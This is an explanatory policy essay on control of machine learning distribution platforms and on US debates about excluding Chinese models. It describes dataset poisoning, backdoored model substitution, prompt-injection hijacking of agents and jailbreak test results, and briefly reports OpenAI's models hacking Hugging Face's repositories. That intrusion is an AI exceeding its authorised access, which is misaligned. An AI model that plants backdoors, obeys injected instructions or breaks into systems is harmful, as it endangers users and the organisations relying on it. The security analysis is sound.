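# Who controls the distribution of machine learning datasets, models and code, and why governments treat it as a security question

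## How datasets, models and code are distributed, and what a distributor can do

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The examples make up a dataset, and the adjusting produces a trained model, which in practice is a large file of numbers called weights. The code for this comes in libraries, collections of ready-made functions that a programmer can call in a line or two. Few developers produce all of this themselves. They download most of it, usually for free, and add what their own product needs.

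*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Google Translate to show how much code developers can save by building on existing resources. In 2016, Google's engineers found that switching to neural networks could cut the product's code from 500,000 lines to 500 and improve its translations. Those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines, and on data and weeks or years of computer time. Google owned TensorFlow, but most developers who work this way own none of the parts they rely on.

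*Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) defines that supply chain as all the data, tools, services, software and hardware that a developer needs to produce a model. Hardware is bought under contract and shipped, while developers download datasets, models and code from repositories, which are online services that store these files and deliver them to anyone who requests them.

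### One application and its suppliers

Suppose a developer in 2026 wants a program that sorts satisfied customer reviews from angry ones. In 2021, Lohn traced the chain of datasets, models and code behind a similar language application. The chain still has the same structure, although some of the names have changed.

She starts with a pretrained model, one already trained on a great deal of text, so that a little further training on reviews will fit it to her task. A likely choice is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. According to Fortune (2026), Qwen leads the world in downloads, ahead of Google with 418 million and Meta with 227 million on Hugging Face in 2026. Alibaba's staff can replace the model file on Hugging Face with a new version, and so can anyone who steals their password. Hugging Face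 can also change the file, because it controls the storage. In Lohn's example, models also passed through Amazon, whose cloud delivered them for Hugging Face.

A user who wants Qwen may well download a version that doesn't come directly from Alibaba. Other developers retrain Qwen for special purposes and upload the results, and CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, puts the number of these derived models at 151,448 on Hugging Face alone. A user who picks one gets weights that a stranger has modified, and has to trust the stranger's claim that the model came from Qwen. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that companies at an industry meeting listed a similar problem among their open questions: how anyone could tell whether a file on Hugging Face labelled Llama, the name of Meta's model family, really was Llama.

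Next she needs reviews labelled "satisfied" or "angry". She might find a free collection on Kaggle, a site for datasets and data-science competitions. Thousands of customers wrote the reviews, and some researcher or student gathered and labelled them. That person could have altered the labels before uploading the file, and Kaggle could alter it afterwards. Data poisoning is changing part of a dataset so that models trained on it learn something the attacker wants. An attacker could do this here simply by marking every review that mentions a certain brand as "satisfied".

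Last, she installs the code, which has the most authors. She needs Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, and PyTorch, a general machine learning library that began at Facebook. Their developers write and discuss the code on GitHub, and she downloads the finished packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index. One command also installs a dozen or more other packages they depend on, including NumPy, which does the arithmetic for most major machine learning libraries. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face when Lohn counted in 2021. Any of them might have introduced a flaw, by accident or on purpose, and the organisations that review and deliver the code might have missed it.

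By the end she has a working program and only a vague idea of who built it. She lacks its provenance, the record of who made a resource, from what, and what anyone has done to it since. This is common. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets because researchers knew so little about which resources had gone into which models.

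Distribution involves four roles. The maker builds a resource. The contributor, who may be someone else, uploads it to a repository or edits it there. The distributor runs the repository. The user downloads the resource and builds on it. One organisation often has several roles: Alibaba makes Qwen and helped to start its own repository, while Hugging Face distributes other people's models and makes the library developers use to run them. Even so, trust in one role gives the user no reason to trust the others. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, identifies eight points between a model's source code and its consumer where an attacker can enter. One is the repository, where a break-in works even when the maker has done everything right.

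### Who runs the main platforms

Hugging Face is the largest repository for models. Three French entrepreneurs founded it in New York in 2016 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*), and the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026. By Nvidia's figures, more than 18 million people were then using the site to share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and more than 200,000 companies used it. The site had a little over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and it added roughly half a million in the next seven months.

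GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code. Its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that developers pushed code (sent in batches of changes) 17.9 billion times in the year. According to Constantin (2026) in *GitHub Universe*, that is more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. AI agents now start 40% of pull requests, which are formal proposals to change a project's code.

PyPI delivers finished packages for Python, the usual programming language of machine learning. The non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, which depends on infrastructure that the company Fastly donates. PyPI (2025) reported 2.56 trillion requests for the year, about 81,000 a second, and more than 130,000 new projects. Google owns Kaggle.

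China has counterparts to the two largest American sites. Alibaba and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started ModelScope, which Hangzhou Municipal Government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) describes as the country's largest community for open models. By March 2026 it had 25 million users and 170,000 models, according to GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), which cites Alibaba's cloud division. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, reports that ModelScope also hosts nearly 30,000 datasets. Gitee hosts code, and its operator, OSCHINA, claims over 13.5 million registered members and 36 million projects.

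The operators reported these numbers themselves, and the numbers measure different things. ModelScope reports more users than Hugging Face but about an eighteenth as many models, which probably reflects how each company defines a user more than where developers spend their time.

### The four powers of a distributor

A distributor delivers contributors' files to users, so it can replace a file, refuse service, see who downloads what, and decide what is easy to find.

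Substitution means delivering something other than what the contributor uploaded. A repository could send nearly everyone the genuine version of a popular model but send one ministry a copy with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The ministry's engineers would test their copy, find that it worked, and deploy it. Lohn points out that someone on the network between sender and receiver can make the same switch if the connection is unencrypted, as it was in 2021 for the site hosting a well-known dataset of handwritten digits. A user can catch a swap by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the genuine one, or by checking the contributor's digital signature, a cryptographic mark of approval. These checks work only if the genuine hash, or the key used to check the signature, came from somewhere the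 attacker does not control.

Refusing service is the one power that users are bound to notice. The US Treasury forced GitHub to restrict access in countries under American sanctions, and developers there lost services that developers elsewhere kept. A repository that enough people depend on is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. Users who are cut off can still use the files they have already downloaded, but they stop receiving corrections and new versions, and the loss grows with time. The RUSI commentary treats losing access as a danger even where everyone trusts the supplier, since a crisis or a shock to supply can interrupt deliveries from an honest company too.

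A distributor can observe its users through its download logs. Hugging Face publishes download counts for every model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who uses whose models, drew on the company's complete download history from June 2020 onward and describes these internal records, with duplicates removed, as more precise than the public counts. To remove duplicates, a company needs some way to recognise that two requests came from the same place. The researchers wanted totals, but an intelligence service with the same access would want to know which firm or ministry had downloaded which model, and who was still installing a library with a known security flaw. PyPI releases its download statistics as a public dataset, but as the operator it still sees each request before anyone else sees a total.

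A distributor's least dramatic power is over what users find. With 3 million models to choose from, users sort by downloads, likes or what is "trending", and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that Hugging Face defines the score behind the trending list. A small change to the formula could move thousands of developers from one model to another, and outsiders could not easily prove that favouritism was the reason. The rankings are also a poor guide to quality. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the lists of the most downloaded and most liked text models differed. Convenience also influences what people use. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that the Transformers library is "the gatekeeper for model releases", because few people will try a model that the library handles badly. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance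 with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the same concern about whether a new owner will steer developers towards its own products.

In practice, anyone who can command the distributor or break into it has all four powers. A court or ministry can order the distributor to use them, and an employee acting alone can use them. An intruder can also be an AI model. Forlini recalls that OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face's repositories in the summer of 2026.

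### Why users gather in one place

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, calls Hugging Face "the primary destination for open models". Developers look for models where most models are, and model makers upload where most developers look, so each new user makes the site more attractive to others, which economists call a network effect. The Transformers library strengthens this effect because it treats a model's name as an address on Hugging Face by default, so tutorials and company code around the world download from the site without anyone having chosen it. The site's labels also record which model descends from which, and a derived model uploaded elsewhere is missing from that record. Download rankings also steer newcomers to the models that earlier users chose.

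The cost of delivery also matters, more than the cost of storage. Everything on PyPI comes to 43.6 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives, but the service transferred 1.92 exabytes in 2025, tens of thousands of times as much. Anybody with modest means can keep a mirror, a copy of a repository's contents served by someone other than its operator, but serving the whole world from it would cost far more.

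A large repository's pull on users is limited because it does not own what it hosts. Alibaba can publish Qwen on both Hugging Face and ModelScope without losing anything, whereas a person who leaves a social network leaves their friends behind. In nine months, ModelScope grew from 16 million users to 25 million and more than doubled the number of models it hosts, which include releases from the French company Mistral. Users can therefore gather around more than one repository, and language and national policy help decide which.

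### Why security services take an interest

An attacker who changes a product at its source can reach its customers without breaking into each one. The standard precedent is SolarWinds, an American company whose network-management program many firms and government agencies used. Russian hackers broke into the company and hid code in an update, which customers then installed. The operation became public in December 2020. Lohn concludes that a relatively simple attack on a supplier can spread across a nation, and warns against treating SolarWinds as unique. Attackers could use a popular library or model in the same way. A model is also harder to inspect than an update, because an analyst can trace what ordinary software does back to its code, while a neural network's weights are only numbers. For that reason, ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, advised in 2022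 that judging a model takes deep knowledge of its provenance, meaning how its makers trained it, on what data, and who had access to it. A developer who downloads a model from a public repository rarely knows all of this. ODNI also observed that American libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch dominated the market, and that other countries saw their dependence on them as a liability.

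## The case for keeping distribution under American and allied control

Other governments may count their dependence on American libraries as a liability, but from Washington the same dependence looks like a safeguard. If American organisations deliver most of the world's machine learning resources, a hostile government has to break into the delivery system and cannot simply give it orders. Lohn ends his 2021 brief by urging the United States to stay dominant in making and distributing datasets, models and code, because dominance "improves the odds that resources are trustworthy". His reasoning comes down to four premises:

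1. Developers rely on shared resources that they cannot fully inspect.
2. Repairing those resources helps little if an untrustworthy network delivers them.
3. Rival states have a record of attacking software at its source.
4. The resources are more likely to be sound if the United States leads in making and distributing them.

### How well the premises hold

Developers often rely on data and code they have not inspected. Many image-recognition systems start from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. Developers who use it avoid repeating that work, but they have no independent check on the labels. Code libraries are also widely reused. In March 2021, PyPI was delivering TensorFlow about four million times a month. In Lohn's experience, programmers usually know little about how such libraries work inside.

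When thousands of people look at popular open code, they can expose its flaws, but public access doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities from 2019 and 34 from 2020, and the increase could simply mean that more people were looking. Lohn's counterexample is OpenSSL, an encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained and whose code anyone could read. In April 2014 its users learned of a flaw, later known as Heartbleed, that had exposed private data for years. At least 44 of the top 100 websites were vulnerable.

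Lohn is right that delivery can fail even when the files are good, but his claim about it is a little too strong. Most people who install a repaired library receive the genuine copy and benefit from the repair, even if some networks are unsafe. Hashes and digital signatures also let users detect a swapped file whoever delivers it, so a cryptographer would object that the distributor's honesty hardly matters. Lohn accepts that these checks would be an improvement but doubts that they are a complete solution. In 2021 he found that machine learning libraries generally did not compare hashes, and those that did often used MD5, which researchers had broken 15 years earlier. An attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash, let inspectors approve the harmless one, and deliver the malicious one. A better hash function would prevent this attack, but no hash function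 can restore access if a government orders a distributor not to serve a country.

Lohn gives good evidence that rival states have the skill and motive to attack software supply chains. Besides SolarWinds, he cites Russia's NotPetya malware, which spread through the software supply chain and did more costly damage than any earlier cyberattack, and a long list of operations that investigators attribute to Chinese hackers. But these hackers mostly broke into other people's companies, and Lohn gives no example of a Chinese repository altering what it delivers. His case against sites such as Gitee is that they would offer one more way to tamper with legitimate resources if machine learning developers came to rely on them. It seems fair to assume that a government willing to hack a supplier would also use one it could instruct. The same assumption applies to any government with capable hackers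 and a large repository in its territory, including that of the United States.

The premise about American leadership is hardest to reconcile with Lohn's own examples. SolarWinds is an American company, and so is Juniper Networks, whose firewall code attackers altered without anyone noticing for years. American control did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's models in 2026 either. A repository can deliver a bad file because its operator obeyed an order or because an outsider broke in, and the operator's nationality mainly affects the first risk. Suppose a foreign repository had a 2% chance in a given year of tampering on its government's orders and a 5% chance of a successful break-in. Moving to an American repository with equally good security and no risk of such orders would cut the user's risk from about 7% to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on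 state-ordered tampering being a good part of the total risk. Lohn doesn't estimate that part, and he concedes that nobody knows exactly how serious the risks are. He claims only that leadership improves the odds, which the objection doesn't refute, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Leading without driving rivals away

Lohn concludes that the government should support American technology companies and their culture of sharing, while "refraining from aggressions that would drive rival nations off these sharing platforms". He is warning against cutting adversaries off from GitHub. American sanctions had already restricted access to the site, and Lohn links those sanctions to China's efforts to build its own sites.

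The American and allied lead in distribution consists largely of other countries' willingness to use the platforms. A government that uses access as a weapon gives its targets a reason to leave, and every departure shrinks the lead. One objection is that open access lets rival armies build on American work, and that power over distribution is worth little if governments may not use it. Lohn replies that the pressure to cut rivals off is short-term, while a rival distribution system, once it exists, could deliver subverted files to anyone who uses it.

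### Why hubs give governments power

A theory from political science helps explain why a government would want this position and why using it is risky. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which begins with how networks grow. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to members that already have many connections. Network effects like those that draw developers to Hugging Face add to this, and central members learn more than the rest, so over time a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, and governments with authority over the hubs gain leverage without having to build them.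 Many of the hubs are in the United States because it led in the relevant technologies when the networks formed.

Farrell and Newman describe two kinds of power that a hub can give a government. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch many, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub or punish them for using it. A government can use either power only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies suited to the job.

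Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. When an international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. SWIFT found this hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and it secretly supplied data for years. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under a European regulation that American pressure had helped bring about. In 2018 it removed Iranian institutions again, this time under threat of American sanctions and against the wishes of the European Union.

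On the internet, by contrast, the US government rarely made technology companies cut anyone off, though American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from them. Farrell and Newman explain that the government had few legal tools to do so, and that several administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

Two of a distributor's four powers closely match Farrell and Newman's theory. Download logs create the panopticon effect for a repository and any government that can demand them, and refusing service is the chokepoint effect. Substitution and ranking have no direct counterpart. In the SWIFT case, governments read and blocked messages, but nobody forged them. Lohn fears substitution most, so the theory supports a different argument from his. He explains how American control might protect American users, while Farrell and Newman explain what that control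 would let Washington do to everyone else. An ally could therefore receive safer files and still be more exposed to American pressure.

The theory also strengthens the case for restraint. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose, and to look for ways out when a powerful state exploits its position. A government that cuts off a rival also loses the ability to monitor it, because users who have left no longer appear in the logs. ModelScope's growth suggests that repositories are easier to leave than SWIFT, which a bank needs because other banks use it. In this respect distribution is somewhat like the oil market, which Farrell and Newman cite as too diversified to have a single point of control.

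Keeping rivals on a shared platform might also deter them from attacking it. Farrell and Newman describe the political scientist Joseph Nye's argument that states with entangled systems are less likely to launch attacks that would harm themselves. This deterrent would be stronger against crude sabotage than against backdoors, because an attacker who plants a backdoor knows which copies contain it and can keep those copies out of its own systems.

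Allies have less say over repositories than they had over SWIFT. SWIFT is based in Europe, so in 2012 the United States and the European Union needed each other's cooperation. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Python Software Foundation are all subject to American law, so "American and allied control" in practice means American control that allies accept. The allies' main leverage is the threat to build or choose alternatives, and Farrell and Newman consider allies defecting the most plausible way for the United States to lose its hubs.

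### The comparison with chips

Lohn supports his warning by noting, in a single sentence, that a similar loss of dominance in semiconductor manufacturing led the United States to stop trusting the availability and security of its computer chips. The comparison works best for security, because people who buy chips and people who download trained models both receive a product too complicated to inspect thoroughly, from a supplier they may not know.

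The comparison with chips works less well for availability. A country that loses its chip supplier soon runs short, because a chip can serve only one customer at a time and a new factory takes years to build. If the same country lost access to Hugging Face, it could fall back on the files it already had and a mirror, which costs far less than a chip factory.

The chip example also complicates the argument for allied control. Much of the most advanced production moved to Taiwan and South Korea, which are American partners. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, available in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the United States and its closest partners have near-monopolies over many of the parts and production steps that chipmaking depends on. If the US government still worries about its chip supply, friendly suppliers have not been enough to reassure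 it, and their exposure to attack or blockade matters too.

The United States also did not lose its lead in chipmaking by shutting rivals out, so the example illustrates how losing a lead can do harm but is not evidence that restraint preserves one. The later case of the Chinese company ZTE is more relevant to restraint. After Washington excluded it from global supply chains in 2018, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers and the need to make its own, according to Farrell and Newman.

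### Who holds the view now

The first half of Lohn's conclusion is now American policy, which adds commercial and diplomatic aims to the security one. The text in AGORA says that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". It also calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology, from hardware to technical standards, to any country that joins an American-led AI alliance, so that allies do not come to depend on rivals' technology. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order issued the same day, says the world should also adopt American "governance models".

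According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Biden administration relied heavily on restricting exports of advanced chips, while the Trump administration actively promotes American technology overseas. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports American open models. It considers them especially important in the Global South, where open systems will probably be the main way people get access to AI.

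The Commerce Department, which runs the export programme, invited groups of companies to propose packages between April and June 2026. Each package had to cover everything from hardware and data to models, security and applications, as Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), and chose the first 33 in November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats offer the packages to foreign buyers, and the chosen ones get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative to build an American-led supply chain for AI and chips. In August the department also started a programme to speed up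 trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The export programme barely affects the repositories that worried Lohn. A foreign ministry might buy an American package that includes a cloud service and business software while its developers keep downloading Qwen for free. Nvidia's 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion mattered more for distribution. Nvidia promises that the site will support open models "from every model builder" and will not require developers to use its chips. If Nvidia keeps that promise, it will come closer than the export programme does to Lohn's idea of an American platform that rivals still use.

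Critics doubt that the programme achieves even its own aims. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Used that way, the programme would add little to American influence. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reports delays and some confusion in the rollout. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China must supply, so a country that wants a share in running the system can only choose a vendor.

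The second half of Lohn's conclusion has held up less well. Lohn wanted adversaries to keep using the shared platforms, but the official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, calls for preventing them from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". In June 2026 the US government put export controls on the newest models of the American company Anthropic, and allies reacted much as Farrell and Newman's theory would predict. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, meaning home-grown AI infrastructure. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. These statements and forecasts do not show that anyone has switched.

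The administration argues that allies do better together. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI as part of Pax Silica. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official who was in Washington for the event, still described his country's goal as strategic autonomy through work with "trusted partners".

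### What "trusted" means

Lohn wants distribution networks "in trusted hands" but never defines the phrase. He calls Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google "generally trustworthy" without saying why. Others apply the word "trusted" to different things. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it for a product when he told Stan's readers in a statement that the United States leads the world in "trusted SI". The Department of Commerce used it for buyers when its call for proposals promised AI systems to "trusted partners". Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out that the AI Action Plan also calls for data centres free of technology from foreign adversaries, which makes trust depend on where a product comes from.

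Whether a distributor deserves trust depends partly on which government is relying on it. The US government has good reason to prefer an American distributor, because it can demand the company's records, investigate a breach and prosecute staff who tamper with files. A French ministry has none of those powers over Hugging Face, and Washington's ability to demand records gives the ministry a reason for caution, as the SWIFT case showed.

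The case also depends on what the distributor has to do. American distributors look fairly trustworthy at delivering files unaltered, because Farrell and Newman's cases include secret surveillance and exclusion but none in which the US government ordered a company to falsify what it carried. The same cases are evidence against trusting them to keep user records private. The sanctions on GitHub and the controls on Anthropic's models give foreign users a reason to keep copies in case they lose access. An ally could sensibly trust an American repository to deliver a file unaltered and still not want it to know who downloaded that file.

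Defenders of American control can reply that every user has to rely on someone, and that abuses are more likely to come out in a country with independent courts and a free press. There is some evidence for this. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Washington changed some of its laws and issued a directive to reassure allies. According to a French parliamentary report quoted by Farrell and Newman, European governments have accepted a good deal of American pressure because of "shared democratic values" and economic interests. But the surveillance was exposed years after it began, and only because a contractor leaked the documents.

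A supplier's nationality is useful evidence about whose orders it might obey, but very weak evidence about whether it protects its passwords, checks its files or admits to a break-in. Lohn himself writes that the bar for earning trust should be higher than the stakes, and nationality alone does not clear it. Even a distributor that clears it can guarantee only that it delivers files unaltered. An American repository that hosts Qwen, for example, can guarantee at most that developers download the same file Alibaba uploaded.

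## The case for keeping out models from rival states

People who see a model's developer as the danger want to keep models from rival states, in practice China, out of American systems. Delivering Alibaba's file intact doesn't address their concern, because they distrust Alibaba itself. The US government has little power over a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing, so supporters of this view focus on the American companies that host, deliver or build on its models.

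Daniel Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department before joining CNAS, has made the fullest case for keeping out models from rival states. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes the dangers, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security in August, proposes a policy to address them.

### Why the maker matters

Remler first points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. He concludes that no Chinese company could refuse a request from them. A 2021 regulation also requires companies to report security flaws to the authorities before making them public. The Chinese state could therefore learn of a weakness in Qwen before Qwen's users do, and exploit it without asking Alibaba to plant anything.

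The usual answer is that users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so their data stays with them and nobody in Beijing can alter the model's replies. Remler accepts that this removes some of the worst risks. They remain for anyone who uses a Chinese model through an API, a connection to a model on someone else's machines, because that user can't even verify which model is replying. But he argues that even a downloaded model has poor resistance to attack and a political slant, because these are in the weights. He also doubts that companies can confine Chinese models to harmless work, since code that a model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

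He also worries about dependence. American companies already use these models widely. Airbnb's customer service agent runs partly on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, compares this with the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

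The comparison is only partly convincing. A carrier has to send engineers out to replace its equipment, while a start-up can often switch models with modest effort. Remler concedes this about start-ups but not about large companies and ministries, which train staff, retrain the model on their own data and build testing and procurement around it. For them, replacing the file is the easiest part of switching. Their dependence is a real problem, though it would be much the same with an American model whose maker went bankrupt or tripled its prices. Remler adds that Beijing might exploit it.

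### What tests of Chinese models have found

The best evidence about the models is an evaluation published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, the American standards agency. CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running the weights on its own machines, so the results reflect the models and not filters in DeepSeek's app.

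One set of tests covered agents, programs that use a model to do tasks for a user, such as reading email, running code or visiting websites. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and handed over login details. Remler also cites figures for older models, in which almost 77% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview.

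CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Unlike a hijacked agent, which harms the company that uses it, a model that helps with fraud harms other people, wherever the fraudster downloaded it.

To measure political slant, CAISI asked models 190 questions in Chinese and English about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how much the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. In English the score rose from 0.9%, below the American models, to 15.9%. Remler concludes that Chinese models are becoming more aligned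 with the party as they improve. The DeepSeek scores fit that conclusion, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next later scored only about 14% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about 25%, so the trend across companies is less clear than he suggests.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included certain details about who the software was for. About 19% of the code had severe security flaws when the prompt gave no such details, compared with about 27% when it said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is the "up to 50%" increase that Remler quotes, or roughly one extra flawed program in every twelve.

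### Carelessness or sabotage

Most of these results look like carelessness. Remler reports that when three Chinese companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, the models refused far fewer of a set of questions about harmful uses of biology. Refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance, and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax. The rates recovered only after public tests had exposed the drop, which Remler takes as a sign that the developers patch their models to match published scores. A saboteur would be unlikely to choose a weakness that any outsider could find with a list of questions.

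Chinese models have a political slant because China's published regulations require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", and developers filter training data and adjust models to comply. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never notice the slant, but a publisher or search engine has more reason to care, because its readers would get the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen Square or Taiwan without knowing where it came from.

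CrowdStrike's result is harder to classify. A fault that worsens when certain subjects come up resembles a backdoor, and Tibetan organisations are an obvious target for the Chinese state. But CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that training it to react negatively to certain subjects might also have worsened its code when they came up. Remler also allows that some of these behaviours may have emerged from the training data without anyone designing them. The fault would also be an unreliable means of sabotage, since nearly three-quarters of the programs in the Tibet test had no severe flaw.

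Remler presents backdoors in Huawei's products as a preview of what could happen with AI, but he gives no example of a Chinese developer planting one in a model. The evidence so far supports charges of negligence and censorship. Sabotage remains a suspicion based on Chinese law and the state's record of hacking.

Whether an agent gives away a bank's password through negligence or sabotage matters for policy. Ordinary tests can reveal negligence in a model from any country, and users can then avoid the model or add protections. A competent saboteur would build a backdoor to pass those tests. If the tests can't find the backdoor, the maker's nationality is one of the few clues left. The House Homeland Security Committee relies on this argument when it warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

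### How the proposed measures would work

The Trump administration considered several restrictions in 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The administration considered them again in 2026, along with proposals to limit what the government itself buys.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a hard-to-get licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government committee approved adding those companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Axios' source expected a listing to cut off American access to the models. That is doubtful, because the list controls what Americans send to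 a company, not what they download from it. A listing can make chips harder to get and lawyers nervous, but it doesn't remove a company's models from repositories. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, yet the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have still built in its models, and Hugging Face used one to investigate its own breach in 2026.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers fit the purpose better. Its programme for information and communications technology and services can prohibit transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control. Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to customers' computers. In January 2025 it banned connected-vehicle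 technology from all suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Following the Kaspersky precedent, officials would name a developer such as Moonshot. For a category ban, they would define which models and uses were too risky and justify the limits with test results. Either approach could bar American firms from hosting the models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

The Kaspersky case applies more closely to APIs than to downloads. Antivirus software stays connected to its maker, which can update it at any time. An open-weight model running on a company's own server has no such connection, so the department would have to argue that the file was dangerous as downloaded.

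A procurement ban governs what the state buys and what its suppliers may use. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, now 188 names long, has shut Alibaba and Baidu out of defence contracts since 30 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The list covers contracts, but anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models without one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would restrict the models themselves. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban from the Defense Department any model linked to one of ten named companies or substantially derived from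 their models.

The rule on derived models is the most ambitious part and the hardest to enforce. It bars a supplier from retraining Qwen a little, renaming it and selling it to the Pentagon. To comply, suppliers must know the provenance of every model they use, and few do. Section 1651 also covers models trained on a banned model's output, and that training may leave no trace in the finished weights. The government has trouble keeping track of the models it uses too. In September Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

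An official advisory would be the mildest step. In 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered warning companies about Chinese AI developers. Remler wants the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue alerts that explain particular weaknesses, how to reduce them and what to use instead. Nobody would have to follow the alerts, but a security manager who ignored one would have to justify that decision after a breach.

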